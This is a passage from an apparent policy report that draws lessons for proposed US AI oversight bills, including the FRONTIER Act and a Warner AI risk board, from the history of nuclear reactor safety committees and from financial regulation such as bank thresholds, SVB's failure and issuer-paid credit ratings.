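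A board can hear from these people without giving them a vote. It could invite a laboratory's engineers to answer questions in public, then ask them to leave before members choose between thresholds. Experts with minor or past ties could vote with a published waiver, but current employees and large shareholders of developers could not. For Warner's bill, this would mean replacing "directly and materially benefit" with a list of ties that disqualify a member from voting on the definition, whichever way the vote would affect the company. The list should include a spouse's shares and a job offer. It should also cover people who sell AI evaluations, since a broader definition would bring them more customers.

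## Giving advice legal weight: the reactor safety committee

An AI board with no conflicts of interest can still have no effect, because an official who may ignore its advice can often avoid asking for it. Congress can give the board's advice more weight while leaving the decision to officials. One American example is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of engineers and scientists who advise the government on nuclear reactors. Congress strengthened the committee's position in 1957, and the government has been weakening it since 2025.

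### Five degrees of weight

| Legal weight | What the official must do | Cost in time | Effect on accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optional consultation | Nothing | None, unless the official asks | The official can avoid experts who might object |
| Mandatory review | Wait for the experts' report | Weeks or months per case | The official can't skip the experts but can keep their doubts quiet |
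| Published report | Let the public read it | Little, apart from removing secrets | Outsiders can compare the advice with the decision |
| Written answer | Give reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice | Some staff time | The official has to defend those reasons |
| Veto | Obey a negative report | Unlimited, if the experts keep refusing | Voters can't remove the people who decided |

Mandatory review needs a deadline. Without one, a committee can block a decision by never finishing its report, which is nearly a veto. Requiring officials to answer the advice in writing achieves some of the same purpose as a veto with much smaller drawbacks, because an official who rejects the advice has to give a reason that will hold up when others read it. If someone sues, a court can examine that reason too.

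### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a consortium led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It planned to name the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed commercial reactors and was also supposed to get companies to build them.

The design was a fast breeder, which produces at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor. The government had a small experimental breeder in Idaho, and in November 1955 part of its core melted during a test, in an accident that took two seconds. The scientists had known this might happen, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slow shutdown method.

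The AEC already had a safeguards committee of outside experts, although no statute required one. On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would be safe at that site. It did not call the reactor dangerous. It listed the experiments it wanted and doubted anyone could finish them before the company's planned start date. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor on the committee, was about 95% confident the experiments would settle the matter, while some members were as little as 50% confident.

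George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker tell the story in "Insuring Against Catastrophe" and neighboring chapters of their official history, *Controlling the Atom*. Brooks told the AEC that the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazards, and that the commissioners should then decide what probability of an accident they would accept, given the project's national importance. This is a sensible way to separate technical findings from decisions about acceptable risk, but the public can judge the commissioners' choice only if it knows what the experts told them.

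The AEC didn't release the letter. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the commissioners hadn't yet voted on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee, partly to argue for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, demanded the full text. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson returned it. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy but didn't receive one.

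Harold Price, the AEC's head of licensing, had a reasonable argument for keeping the committee's letter secret. His staff and the committee often argued about a design until both were satisfied, so a letter written partway through could mislead. But Price had given the company a copy in mid-June, so it could prepare an answer to a letter that the people who would live near the reactor couldn't read.

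On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit. By then the company had promised to do many of the tests, and it would have to solve the safety problems before getting an operating licence. Murray voted no, and his colleagues refused to mention the split in the press release. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told the commissioners that his view of the letter hadn't changed, but a week later he wrote to his members that the AEC had not gone against their advice. The scandal was therefore more about secrecy than about officials overruling experts. After three unions challenged the permit, the AEC released the letter in October and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

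The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked for a gradual start-up, and its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) concerned an application to run the plant at no more than one megawatt of heat. In October 1966, with the reactor running at higher power, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. Brooks had warned ten years earlier that in a new technology the surprises can be "matters of apparently trivial detail". The accident supports his case for testing a prototype somewhere remote, though it doesn't prove that the permit was wrong, since the containment building worked.

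### The 1957 law and the veto Congress refused

Anderson responded by writing the committee into law. *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957) required it to review and report on every application for a power reactor. The report became part of the application's record and was public except for classified material. The law also required the AEC to hold a hearing on each application.

AEC officials had argued that published reports would be less candid, that good scientists might refuse to serve if their individual positions became public, and that compulsory hearings would cause delay. Most of the committee's members didn't want routine publication either. But the AEC badly wanted another part of the same bill, which provided government cover for reactor accidents beyond what private insurers would pay. General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago if it didn't get this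 protection. The AEC accepted Anderson's clauses in order to get the insurance.

Representative Chet Holifield of California wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license any reactor that received an unfavorable report from the committee. He said this "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

A veto would probably have changed the advice as well as its effect. Brooks thought the members could be very cautious because somebody else would weigh the benefits. If their letter had been binding, they would have had to weigh the benefits themselves, or block the reactor until the least confident member was satisfied. Some might have understated their doubts to avoid ending the project. An AI board with a veto over releases would face the same choice, and it would know much less about medical research or competition with China than about the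 model's test scores.

### How the committee works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, appoints up to 15 members to the committee for four-year terms. Members choose their own chair. They normally serve at most three terms, according to NRC's *ACRS Membership*, which lists expertise in fields from chemistry and metallurgy to digital controls and severe accidents. A small NRC staff supports them, and they can bring in consultants. Members must be able to give about 100 days a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026). The law provides for daily pay, despite the word "unpaid" in that title.

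That is a lot to ask of someone with another job, and many of the people who qualify have spent their careers in the industry or the government. The NRC (2026) said in January that a new member, Annie Kammerer, had worked for the NRC, consulted for nuclear companies, and led technical work on very small reactors at the Pentagon. An AI board that needed 100 days a year from each member would have trouble recruiting anyone whose employer didn't want them on it.

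In a typical review, the NRC's staff evaluate the reactor, and a subcommittee questions the staff and the applicant. The full committee then meets, mostly in public, and writes to the Commission. Members who disagree can add their own comments. The NRC's senior manager usually replies in writing, and the commissioners decide. They can license a reactor despite an unfavorable letter, but anyone can read the letter. The public can still read letters from the committee's first months under the new law in the NRC's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*.

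The 1957 law didn't require the Commission to answer the committee. An NRC regulation did, but only when the committee recommended a new safety rule. The Commission could still reject the recommendation, but it had to respond within 90 days and explain why.

### Why Congress split the AEC

After the Fermi permit, Anderson and Holifield both called for one agency to promote nuclear power and another to regulate it. Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, answered that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose daily contact with the government's laboratories. They also thought one body should weigh safety against the benefits of cheap power. David Toll, a congressional lawyer who studied the question for Anderson, accepted that these arguments were fairly strong in 1957 but expected them to weaken once companies sold nuclear power commercially.

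By the early 1970s companies had ordered dozens of large reactors, and the AEC's two jobs had become much harder to reconcile. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some experts from the government's own laboratories said they doubted the systems the AEC was prepared to accept. In 1973 the AEC released papers from a study of accident damage that it had withheld since the mid-1960s. Because the AEC also wanted reactors built, it had an obvious motive for accepting the systems and withholding the papers, whether or not that was the reason, and even its sound decisions were becoming hard to trust.

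Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over licensing, and a new energy agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. Safety was one reason for the change, but after the 1973 oil embargo Congress and the White House also wanted a single agency to develop every kind of energy. The NRC has five commissioners who serve five-year terms, and the U.S. Code allows no more than three from the same party.

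The FRONTIER Act would again make one agency both promote and regulate a technology, this time AI. The Commerce Department, which would license the private assessors and could suspend a model, also promotes American exports, including AI. Price and Mitchell's argument about recruiting has some force here, since few agencies employ people who can test a frontier model. But a commerce secretary whose job includes promoting American AI abroad is not the ideal person to suspend it. A public letter from experts would therefore matter more in that department than in one that only regulated.

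### "Adequate protection" and "acceptable" risk

The Atomic Energy Act requires a reactor to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety but doesn't define the phrase. Price told Congress in 1956 that it would be fruitless to write comprehensive standards while engineers were still inventing the reactors. For years the AEC judged each design and site separately.

One early attempt at a rule came from the committee's predecessor, which in 1948 proposed a formula for how far a reactor's controlled area should extend:

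distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts of heat)

The formula required one mile for a small reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat, and would have required 17 for a modern power station producing about 3 million. It assumed that half of the radioactive material would escape in a cloud and that no building would contain it. Engineers then began enclosing reactors in steel or concrete, and the AEC let companies build much closer to cities. Congress had not amended the law, but the meaning of "adequate" had changed a great deal.

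The NRC published numerical safety goals in 1986. Under one of them, a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. That risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The goals guide the NRC but don't define adequate protection, which is still a matter of judgment. NRC Commissioner Douglas Weaver told a 2026 conference that what adequate protection requires "may change over time", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). He thought some of the large safety margins in older designs could shrink.

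The standard in the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, is also open-ended, but its "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" depend on weighing benefits against risks. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may when it asks for anything beyond that. A reactor must therefore reach a minimum level of safety however useful its electricity is. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that speeds up cancer research could pass with a risk that would fail a model for making videos, although the people near a resulting disaster would be in the same danger.

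The two standards also differ in who interprets them. The NRC interprets its standard through rules and decisions, with the committee's letters on the record. Under the House bill, each IVO, or licensed private assessor, would use its own methods, subject to approval by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Two IVOs could therefore reach different answers about the same model, and the developer would choose which to hire. The bill does discourage leniency, because an IVO would lose its licence if models it verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. Congress could also have a standing committee publish its opinion of every IVO's methods, so that someone other than the Under Secretary compared them.

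Reactor experts once had as little basis for estimating the likelihood of catastrophe as AI experts have now. For a 1957 study, AEC researchers asked specialists how likely a reactor was to release large amounts of radioactive material into its surroundings. Only a few would give numbers, which ranged from one chance in 100,000 a year to one in a billion. If 100 reactors were running and each such accident killed 3,000 people, the highest estimate would mean an average of three deaths a year, and the lowest an average of one death every 3,300 years. The study warned that the numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

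Regulators required containment buildings and backup cooling without waiting for better numbers, which made sense at either end of the range of estimates. AI regulators could similarly require specific protections, such as security for model weights or limits on what an agent can reach, without first agreeing on the probability of disaster. The House bill's definition makes this harder because an assessor has to compare the risk with the benefits, and the difference between three deaths a year and almost none matters to that comparison.

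### Delay and errors

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), argues that nuclear regulation is too slow. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. The order blames an effort to prevent remote risks regardless of cost, and points out that other sources of energy also harm people. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a long review increases their fees as well as delaying their projects.

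The safeguards committee is a small part of this. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, found that its reviews took about 3% to 11% of the total time for licensing new reactors, or between six weeks and five months of a four-year application. They couldn't estimate the cost reliably because the NRC hasn't published enough data. The committee is also unlikely to be the main cause because it was already reviewing every power reactor during most of the years when the government authorized 133 of them.

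Bowen and colleagues think some of the committee's reviews may still add little. NRC regulations sent it every application to renew an operating licence, including those for familiar designs with decades of operating records. It also has to review new plants that copy an approved design. These reviews take months that the members could spend studying something new. The AEC's general manager had already warned the commissioners in 1957 that licensing work might crowd out the committee's work on standards.

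The best argument for the committee is its record of noticing safety problems. In 1966 its members realized that melted fuel in the much larger reactors companies were ordering might break through the containment. They pressed the AEC, which set up a task force and then demanded better emergency cooling. In March 2020 the committee identified a potential flaw in a small reactor designed by NuScale. The reactor uses boron in its cooling water to restrain the nuclear reaction. During a long emergency shutdown, water with too little boron could collect outside the core and then flow back in, which might restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so that the boron would mix properly.

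We can't tell from these cases how many errors the NRC's staff or the companies would have caught on their own. But both involved new technology, and in both the fix came before an accident. A few months' delay is reasonable when a review can catch such errors, but it is hard to justify for a reactor that differs from the last one only in its location.

### What the 2025 order changed

The order directs the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It also sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor. The NRC had earlier described four main purposes for the committee, including starting its own reviews of general safety problems. By January 2026, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* described the committee's minimum functions as reviewing new reactors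 and proposed safety standards.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule to make the change permanent. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule ends the compulsory review of licence renewals and the committee's regular reviews of NRC safety research. It also removes the Commission's duty to respond to a proposal for a new safety rule within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The House has passed a bill that would put the order's instructions on the committee into law, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

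The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the reform "focuses that expertise where it matters most", in an announcement reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman also supported it. Dropping most renewal reviews seems right. Ending the duty to reply is harder to justify, because a 90-day letter about a general rule doesn't delay any reactor. The NRC expects the change to save about $16 million, or less than $400,000 per year after discounting, which is very little compared with the cost of one reactor.

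The new minimum of seven members wouldn't by itself shrink the committee, which has had nine over the past year. But seven people would struggle to cover the dozen or so specialties the NRC has listed, so the committee might depend more on consultants.

Bowen and colleagues recommend that Congress instead let the committee decline reviews it considers unnecessary. The NRC's rule leaves extra reviews to the commissioners' discretion. Either reform would save time on routine applications, but under the NRC's rule the commissioners could refuse a review when the committee is worried about something they would rather not hear about.

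The practical lesson for drafters of an AI law is that a duty is more secure in a statute than in a regulation. The president couldn't remove the compulsory review of new reactors or the public report by order, because both are in the statute. The duty to reply was only in a regulation, which the NRC could repeal without a vote in Congress. Senator Warner's bill could require the commerce secretary to answer the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in writing, and that requirement would be harder to remove if it were in the bill than if it were in a rule or bylaw adopted afterwards.

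### Where the comparison fails

Companies propose few reactor designs, and each takes years to build, but a frontier AI model can be out of date within months. The safeguards committee scheduled ten full meetings for 2026. If five AI developers each released four major versions a year, a board on that schedule would have to review two at every meeting, and the developers would keep changing the models afterwards. The board would have to focus on models with new abilities and leave routine updates to staff.

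A reactor also has a fixed address and a known amount of fuel. The AEC's 1957 study could start from the radioactive material in a core, assume that half of it escaped, and estimate up to 3,400 deaths from a plant 30 miles from a city. The study didn't present this as an upper limit, since worse weather could cause more damage, but the contents of the reactor were known. Nobody can make an equivalent inventory for a model that thousands of people can copy and connect to other software.

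The government had also paid for much of the basic research. It owned the Idaho reactor that melted, and its scientists explained the accident to the committee and the company within months. AI companies run most of the comparable experiments on frontier models and decide which results to share. A board with every legal power in the table would still write poor letters if it saw only the reassuring results, so a law that requires a board to review models must also entitle it to see the evidence.

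The 1956 committee is a closer match for an AI board than today's committee. It had little operating experience, no settled standards, and members who disagreed about the odds, but it could still state which facts were missing and which experiments would supply them. An AI board could do the same for a new model in a few weeks. Congress could require the commerce secretary to publish the board's letter and answer it before the developer released the model. If the board missed its deadline, the secretary could proceed without it but would have to tell the public that the board hadn't finished.

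## Raising thresholds and paying evaluators: the record of financial regulation

The FRONTIER Act relies on thresholds for company size and on private assessors whom developers choose and pay. Neither played much part in the history of reactor licensing, but financial regulators have decades of experience with both. In 2010 Congress set a size threshold for stricter bank rules, and in 2018 it raised it after banks lobbied for the change. Since the 1970s, credit rating agencies have charged the companies whose debt they rate.

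### The $50 billion threshold

Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to write stricter rules for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly). Large banks also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate how they would fare in a severe downturn.

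A bank's assets are a proxy for the danger it poses, as training compute is for an AI model. A bank with $60 billion in simple loans may be safer than one with $40 billion in risky ones, but anyone can look up a bank's total assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked senators to raise the threshold to $250 billion. His bank, which served technology start-ups, was approaching $50 billion. According to Mother Jones (2023), he said the checks would cost it millions that it could otherwise lend to growing businesses, and that they were unnecessary because of its "low risk profile".

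Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in May 2018, when SVB had just passed $50 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported. Opponents had argued that the benefits would go mainly to the affected banks while everyone else bore the added risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. SVB's lobbying alone probably didn't bring about the change, since many regional banks wanted it and senators from both parties voted for it. The Intercept (2023) found that the bank's lobbyists also began approaching the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 2018, but their disclosures don't show what they asked for.

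The new law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest set of rules to banks like SVB. It had also raised its threshold for intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

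Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully, and the bank put much of the money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

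The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first, then supervisors who underestimated the bank's problems and were slow to make it fix the ones they found. It also blamed a change in supervisory policy and the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in 2022, so he was partly criticizing his predecessor's decisions. But the review also harshly criticized his own staff, and it included confidential documents that outsiders could compare with its conclusions.

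The Federal Reserve also estimated how SVB would have fared without the 2018 law and the rules that followed it:

| Requirement | Rules in force in March 2023 | Without the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | Due in 2024 | 2020 |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | None | Annual and mid-year |
| Liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | No standard ratio yet | About $14 billion short in February 2023 |
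| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Not counted in capital | Capital $1.9 billion lower at the end of 2022 |

The liquidity requirement compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it would lose in a crisis:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio has to be at least 100%, and SVB's would have been about 83% in February 2023. A $14 billion shortfall at that ratio implies projected outflows under the formula of roughly $80 billion over 30 days. Customers tried to withdraw well over $100 billion in two days. A bank that met the old requirement could therefore still have run out of cash, although customers might have been less frightened of a stronger bank. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that higher requirements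 "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Under the old rules, the full liquidity requirement applied to banks with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, not to every bank above the $50 billion threshold. SVB passed the second figure in 2020, but regulators had dropped that test the year before. Someone who followed only the number in the statute would have missed one of the most important changes. Had the test remained, though, SVB might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the requirement.

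SVB's growth also exposed a problem with transition periods. The bank crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but the rules gave it more than two years to prepare for its first stress test, and it collapsed before the test took place. The stricter rules did not apply to Signature and First Republic, the other two large banks that collapsed in spring 2023, because Congress had written the rules for bank holding companies and neither bank had one.

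Supervisors still had considerable power over SVB. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But supervisors' scheduled hours at the bank had fallen by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. Staff told the review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, though the Federal Reserve said no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an agreement requiring it to improve its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

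### A seat on the regulator's board

From 2019 until the day his bank failed, Becker was also a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. He held one of three seats that local banks fill by election. Directors in those seats take no part in choosing the regional bank's president, according to Bloomberg News' *SVB CEO No Longer on San Francisco Fed's Board After Bank Fails* (2023). Senator Bernie Sanders called the arrangement absurd and said he would introduce a bill to keep big-bank executives off these boards, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders says SVB's CEO was on the regional Fed board* (2023).

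Directors of the regional banks don't take part in supervision, however, as *SF Fed bank's Daly not responsible for SVB failure* (Saphir, 2023) pointed out. The review found no unethical behavior by supervisors. There is better evidence that the bank benefited from the new rules and the cautious mood among supervisors than from Becker's attendance at board meetings, though his seat looks terrible in hindsight. Sanders's proposal would still be worthwhile for public trust, since a regional bank can find business people for its board who don't run a bank it supervises.

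### AI thresholds that have already moved

The size threshold for AI assessments rose before Congress had voted on it. An earlier discussion draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed private assessor (IVO), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It requires IVOs only for very large developers, whose revenue must exceed $5 billion over 36 months, an average of about $1.7 billion a year. If the draft's figure was annual, like California's, the revenue threshold more than tripled.

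The sponsors may have had a good reason, because there will be few qualified assessors at first. But a company between the old and new thresholds now has an incentive to defend the higher one, as SVB did. The Under Secretary's power to raise the thresholds but not lower them would help such a company.

The 36-month total also favors companies that grow quickly. A developer that earned $350 million two years ago, $1.05 billion last year and $3.15 billion this year would be under the threshold, with a total of $4.55 billion, while a company that earned a steady $1.7 billion each year would be over it. Congress could cover any company that meets either the three-year figure or a third of that figure in the latest year. But the bill gives a newly covered developer only 90 days to hire an IVO once the system is running, which is much better than the years SVB had.

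### Designating companies one at a time

An insurer that owns no bank can also cause a financial crisis, as AIG nearly did in 2008. Dodd-Frank therefore set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which consists mostly of the heads of financial regulators, and let it choose individual companies for supervision by the Federal Reserve. To designate a company, the council needs the votes of two-thirds of its ten voting members, including the treasury secretary's. It used $50 billion in assets, along with measures of debt and derivatives, to select companies for review, and then studied each one individually.

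The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in 2014. The vote on MetLife was nine to one. The dissenter, Roy Woodall, held the seat that the law reserves for someone with insurance expertise, but the law didn't require the other members to give his view extra weight.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation. She found that the council had assumed MetLife was in distress and asked only how far the damage would spread, although it had said in its own guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. She also held that the council should have considered what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case in 2018 under the Trump administration. The council had released GE Capital in 2016 after the company sold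 much of its business. By the end of 2018 it had also released AIG and Prudential, and no company remained designated.

Case-by-case designation can reach a company that a threshold misses, such as Birch, the invented developer with the small hacking model. It can also change how a company behaves, as when GE Capital made itself smaller and simpler. But it led to only four designations and one lawsuit in eight years, and a rich company can make each designation expensive.

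An AI agency would find the MetLife ruling particularly hard to satisfy, since nobody can say with much confidence how likely a particular model is to cause a catastrophe. If Congress lets an agency designate models below a compute threshold, Congress should specify whether the agency must estimate that likelihood and weigh the developer's costs. Otherwise, the first company to sue will ask a judge to decide both questions.

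### Three advisory councils in finance

The Federal Reserve has had a statutory council of bankers, the Federal Advisory Council, since 1913. The board of each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks chooses one member from its district. The council must meet the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington at least four times a year and can advise them on almost anything they do. The governors don't have to follow the advice, but the law guarantees banks regular access to them.

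People who borrow from banks have a weaker guarantee. In 2015 the Federal Reserve created a Community Advisory Council to hear about the needs of consumers and poorer neighborhoods, but it did so on its own initiative and could close the council the same way. An AI law would repeat this imbalance if it gave developers a permanent statutory seat and left everyone else's representation to the commerce secretary's discretion.

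Dodd-Frank created an Investor Advisory Committee at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of stocks and bonds. The committee has 10 to 20 members who represent individual and institutional investors, plus a state securities regulator, a representative of older people and the SEC's own investor advocate. Whenever the committee submits a recommendation, the SEC must "promptly" publish a statement that assesses it and discloses what action, if any, the SEC intends to take. The duty is in the statute, so the SEC can't repeal it the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission repealed its 90-day rule.

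The right to an answer has limited value by itself. In November 2013 the committee recommended that brokers who give advice owe customers the same fiduciary duty as investment advisers, a duty to put the customer's interests first. The SEC adopted a different standard in 2019, though investors could at least compare it with the recommendation. For an AI board, a fixed deadline would work better than "promptly", because a company could release several models before the commerce secretary gave an answer that still counted as prompt.

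### How rating agencies came to be paid by issuers

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings by subscription, but photocopiers made it easier for them to share ratings without paying. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds. The US government also gave ratings legal force. From 1975, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from approved agencies.

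Under this model, an issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire another. An issuer with one bond has little bargaining power. But in the 2000s, a few investment banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities, and each bank brought the agencies a great deal of business. An agency typically earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, so banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay for the one they liked.

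The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The downgrades show how bad the ratings were, but they don't establish that fees were the reason. The agencies' models also relied on years of rising house prices, and some investors who earned no such fees made the same mistake.

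John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang came closer to separating the two explanations in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, bundles of debt divided into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency had often made the AAA slice larger than its own main model supported, by about 12 percentage points on average. The bundles with the largest adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If analysts had been honestly correcting for something the model left out, the adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate.

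Evidence from the 1970s is clearer, because the two main agencies began charging issuers at different times. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated among bonds that would bring S&P higher fees or had weaker credit quality, as one would expect if payment influenced the ratings.

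Competition may have made this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Fitch's growth wasn't random, so something else about the industries where it grew may have contributed. But the finding counts against the idea that competition between paid assessors raises standards by itself.

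### What the reforms changed

Regulators left the issuer-pays model in place and tried to limit its effects. In 2008 the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for reviewing mortgage securities whether or not the bank chose their rating. Dodd-Frank later created an SEC office to examine every registered agency each year. It also required agencies to publish their record of past ratings and regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules.

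In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign an agency to rate each new structured security, so that the bank couldn't choose the agency. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC never adopted an assignment system, so there is almost no record in finance of how the strongest remedy for rating shopping works.

There is good evidence from pollution control, however. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some measurements.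 Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

Legal liability had more mixed results. Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue rating agencies. They responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in some legally required documents, which halted part of the bond market until the SEC suspended the requirement to include them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, without becoming more accurate. Assessors who fear lawsuits may protect themselves by rating everything as riskier.

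### How the FRONTIER Act's assessors would work

An applicant for an IVO licence must give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, its procedure for checking that developers fix problems, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence" from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a material change compromises that independence.

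The U.S. House bill leaves the definition of independence to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, due 180 days after enactment. Those regulations would have to specify whether an IVO may sell safety advice to a developer it assesses, accept free computing credits, or employ former laboratory staff who still own shares. A company that took all its revenue from developers could hardly be independent of the industry in the ordinary sense, but the bill is clearly written on the assumption that developers will hire IVOs.

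The bill's payment rules are stricter for the less important review, the yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The bill has no such rules for IVOs, which judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Under Secretary could add them by regulation, but Congress could settle the matter by copying two sentences from the audit section into the section on IVOs.

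An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and the process is fairly demanding:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay it or have it softened after reading it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
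4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. These extra assessments would work best if the Under Secretary ordered them at random and sent a different IVO, but the bill doesn't require either.

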